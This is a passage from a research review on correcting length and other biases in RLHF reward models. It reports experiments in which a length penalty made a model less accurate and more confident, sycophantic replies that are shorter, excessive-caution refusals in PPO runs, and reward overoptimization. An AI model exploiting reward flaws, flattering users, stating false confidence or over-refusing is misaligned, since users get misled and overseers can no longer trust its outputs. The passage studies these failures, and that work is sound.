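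### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score the answers and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They ran each of the three versions with four random seeds, making twelve runs of 600 steps each. The KL coefficient was 0.02 throughout, which corresponds to β = 50.

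They then gave the models MMLU questions, which need only a single letter, and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which need a written answer. The models stated how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be correct. Calibration error measures how far these stated probabilities are from the actual rates of correct answers. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one. The last row gives the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after the user asked whether it was sure.

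| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers lost under pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

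Training without the penalty left confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy close to where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. Rescaling the stated probabilities couldn't repair it, because the AUC depends only on their order and rescaling wouldn't correct the wrong answers.

The researchers classify this as harmful substitution because the model became less accurate and more confident. They suggest that longer answers contain more hedging and that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty would then add to the existing pressure to drop hedges.

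The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The penalty might have damaged the answers directly, with the small rise in confidence as a by-product. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence among the answers these policies wrote, which they would need to show to support their explanation.

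They also didn't measure whether the penalized models refused more questions, though they think this unlikely. The steady MMLU score suggests that the models kept their knowledge. But MMLU answers are single letters, so the score can't show whether a habit of brevity harms written answers.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would by itself produce an error of only about three points either way, so most of this width must come from differences between the four runs. Most changes under the weaker penalty were too small to distinguish from chance.

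Sycophancy did not change significantly either. The researchers point out that the starting model already gave in often, which left less room for an increase. Still, in the runs without a penalty, the model gave in 58% of the time, so the rate could have risen considerably.

All twelve runs used the same starting model, reward model and training prompts, and one language model graded the trivia answers. The proof implies that other combinations could behave differently. A separate group's audit of this reward model makes it plausible that other biases could also replace a corrected one. Of the 17 features examined, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judged to make answers worse, including invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The audit didn't cover confidence, and a policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward.

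### Testing published corrections on the answers they select

Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether two published length corrections still worked when the reward model chose among answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues' method subtracts a length curve from the scores, while Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the activations. Lamparth and colleagues reused the five reward models and the best-of-64 selection from Fein and colleagues' experiments, fitting the corrections on one group of prompts and testing them on another.

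On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table shows the correlations within prompts before and after the subtraction. The length-controlled win rate compares the selected answers with those the uncorrected reward model selected, so 50% means no difference.

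| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | Win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.297 → +0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.030 → +0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.022 → +0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → +0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
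| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → +0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correction made the four recent reward models favour shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Differences between prompts probably explain this. Suppose definitions average 100 words and score 1 point, while travel plans average 500 words and score 3. Within each group, length has no effect on the score. A curve fitted to both groups rises by half a point per 100 words, and subtracting it gives the shorter of any two definitions the higher score. In mathematics, harder problems may lead to longer solutions with lower scores. The fitted curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would reward length.

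The correction had small effects on the selected answers. It significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and significantly raised it for two others, by less than two points each. Changes in length can also affect a length-controlled win rate, so the lower rates aren't conclusive. The clearest loss was the AllenAI model's 3.6-point drop in accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers tested only one correction strength, although Huang and colleagues leave it to developers to adjust the strength.

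Removing the length direction did better on average, though not for the AllenAI model. Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Neither test measured changes in confidence or sycophancy, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution.

### What published studies leave unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the new best-of-64 tests. Another 12 reported that a trained or selected policy improved, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect or a substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers got better.

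None of the 30 supplied enough evidence to establish a clean success, and none measured the confidence of the policy's answers. A method may still have worked perfectly even if nobody checked the other biases. But a developer choosing among these methods can't tell from the published results whether an improvement on length made something else worse.

Correcting length bias can also make a reward model less accurate on some prompts, and an average can hide this loss. According to the survey, Bu, Huo and colleagues tested two existing approaches, balancing the training pairs and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

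Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting models, then reporting accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Their GRPO experiment used only one starting model. A model that does well on these measures could still have shifted toward something nobody measured, such as flattering language or invented details.

### Answers that side with the user are shorter

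A length penalty could do harm by favouring sycophantic replies, which were shorter in one analysis. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The replies came from the dataset behind Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophantic advice. A language model labelled 39% of the replies as endorsing what the user had done. These were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after the researchers controlled for the model and the post.

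A likely reason is that criticism needs more explanation than approval. If a token is about four characters, the difference in length is roughly 31 tokens. The strongest penalty in the GRPO experiment would then give the average endorsing reply an advantage of about 2.5 points. A reward that favours length would instead restrain this kind of sycophancy, as the length bonus did in the pasta example.

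The link between length and sycophancy depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. The models also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each user, and those verdicts were not clearly related to reply length. The two measures agreed on only 72% of replies. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, training against an uncorrected reward made answers longer and more sycophantic. A length penalty might therefore reduce sycophancy in one setting and increase it in another.

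The GRPO experiment doesn't settle the question, because it measured whether models abandoned correct facts under pushback. A model could have become more likely to approve of a user's bad behaviour without its score on that test changing.

### When better scores stop meaning better answers

A decline after a correction could also come from optimizing too hard. The standard evidence is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the score from a "gold" reward model eventually fell as optimization against smaller reward models continued. The gold model had learned from human comparisons, so its labels could reflect human tastes. But Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the gold model's score, so those tastes did not count as errors. The decline came from differences between the smaller models and the gold model.

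In that experiment, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved. At a given divergence, it raised the policy's score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. Compared with smaller policies, larger ones started out better and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. The size of the reward model, by contrast, changed the shape of the curve of gold score against divergence in a regular way.

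More recently, Aouad and colleagues developed a formula that predicts performance from the divergence and the amount of preference data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation and held both for best-of-N and for directly reweighting the policy's answers. It works without identifying any bias, but its good fit doesn't rule out that the errors come from specific biases, because more data could reduce many of them at once.

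*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in DPO, which has no separate reward model, and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not relieve the problem and may have made it worse. This is direct evidence that length is not the only cause of the decline.

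Park and colleagues' experiments with length-regularized DPO suggest the opposite, because the length term removed the early peak in the win rate on hh-rlhf. Weaker optimization could explain part of that result, since the policy also stayed closer to the starting model. It can't explain their other comparisons, where models trained with the length term moved further from the starting model than others with similar average response length and still won more often, so what was rewarded mattered more there than how far the model moved.

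In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty while training three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate judged by GPT-4 still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was refusing requests out of excessive caution. The evidence for that fault consists of example answers. Miao and colleagues did not compare the refusal rate with that of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused the fault.

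The loss of accuracy in the GRPO experiment on length and confidence is harder to attribute to the amount of optimization, because the policies trained without a penalty used the same β and number of steps and kept their accuracy. But the penalty also changed the differences in reward between answers, so the penalized policies may have moved further from the starting model at the same β. Comparing accuracy at equal divergence from that model would show whether this explains the loss.

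### More biases, or optimization itself?

A late decline after a length correction is compatible with both explanations. Take Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-N, d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at 2 when the divergence is 4, and returns to zero when the divergence is 16. Now suppose length bias causes half of b, and a correction removes it without changing a:

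| KL divergence | Gold score before correction | Gold score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 36 | −6 | 3 |
| 64 | −16 | 0 |

The correction moves the peak from a divergence of 4 to 16 and doubles its height, but the score still declines afterwards. Researchers would therefore think the problem solved if they stopped at 16, but might conclude that the correction had achieved nothing if they continued to 64.

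If named biases cause most of the harm, each successful correction should move the peak in answer quality to a greater divergence from the starting model. Answers written after the peak should also share a recognizable fault, and penalizing it should move the peak again. If the harm instead comes from optimizing against any imperfect reward, removing a named bias should leave the peak roughly where it was. A new fault should then appear at about the same divergence, and stopping earlier or collecting more preference data should help more than another correction.

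The evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues' results on hh-rlhf fit the first prediction, and the failure of length regularization in the later DPO experiments fits the second. The excessive refusals in the PPO runs could be another bias that developers might correct, or just the next of many faults to appear.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bias. The difference between the learned reward and true quality is a feature of an answer, so in principle correcting that one feature perfectly could remove all the harm. Blaming specific biases is useful only if a few recognizable ones cause most of the harm and recur across models and prompts. The audit that found 10 undesirable preferences in a single reward model suggests that the list may be long. But it didn't measure how much each one would harm a trained policy, so a few could still cause most of the harm.

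*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a correction that doesn't depend on a list of known biases. It trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In the compressed representation that remains, answers that exploit the reward appear as outliers, and training penalizes the policy for moving toward them. This penalty targets particular kinds of answers rather than limiting optimization in general, and it applies even when nobody can say what is wrong with those answers. But an unusual answer may also be unusually good, so the method still needs an independent check of quality.
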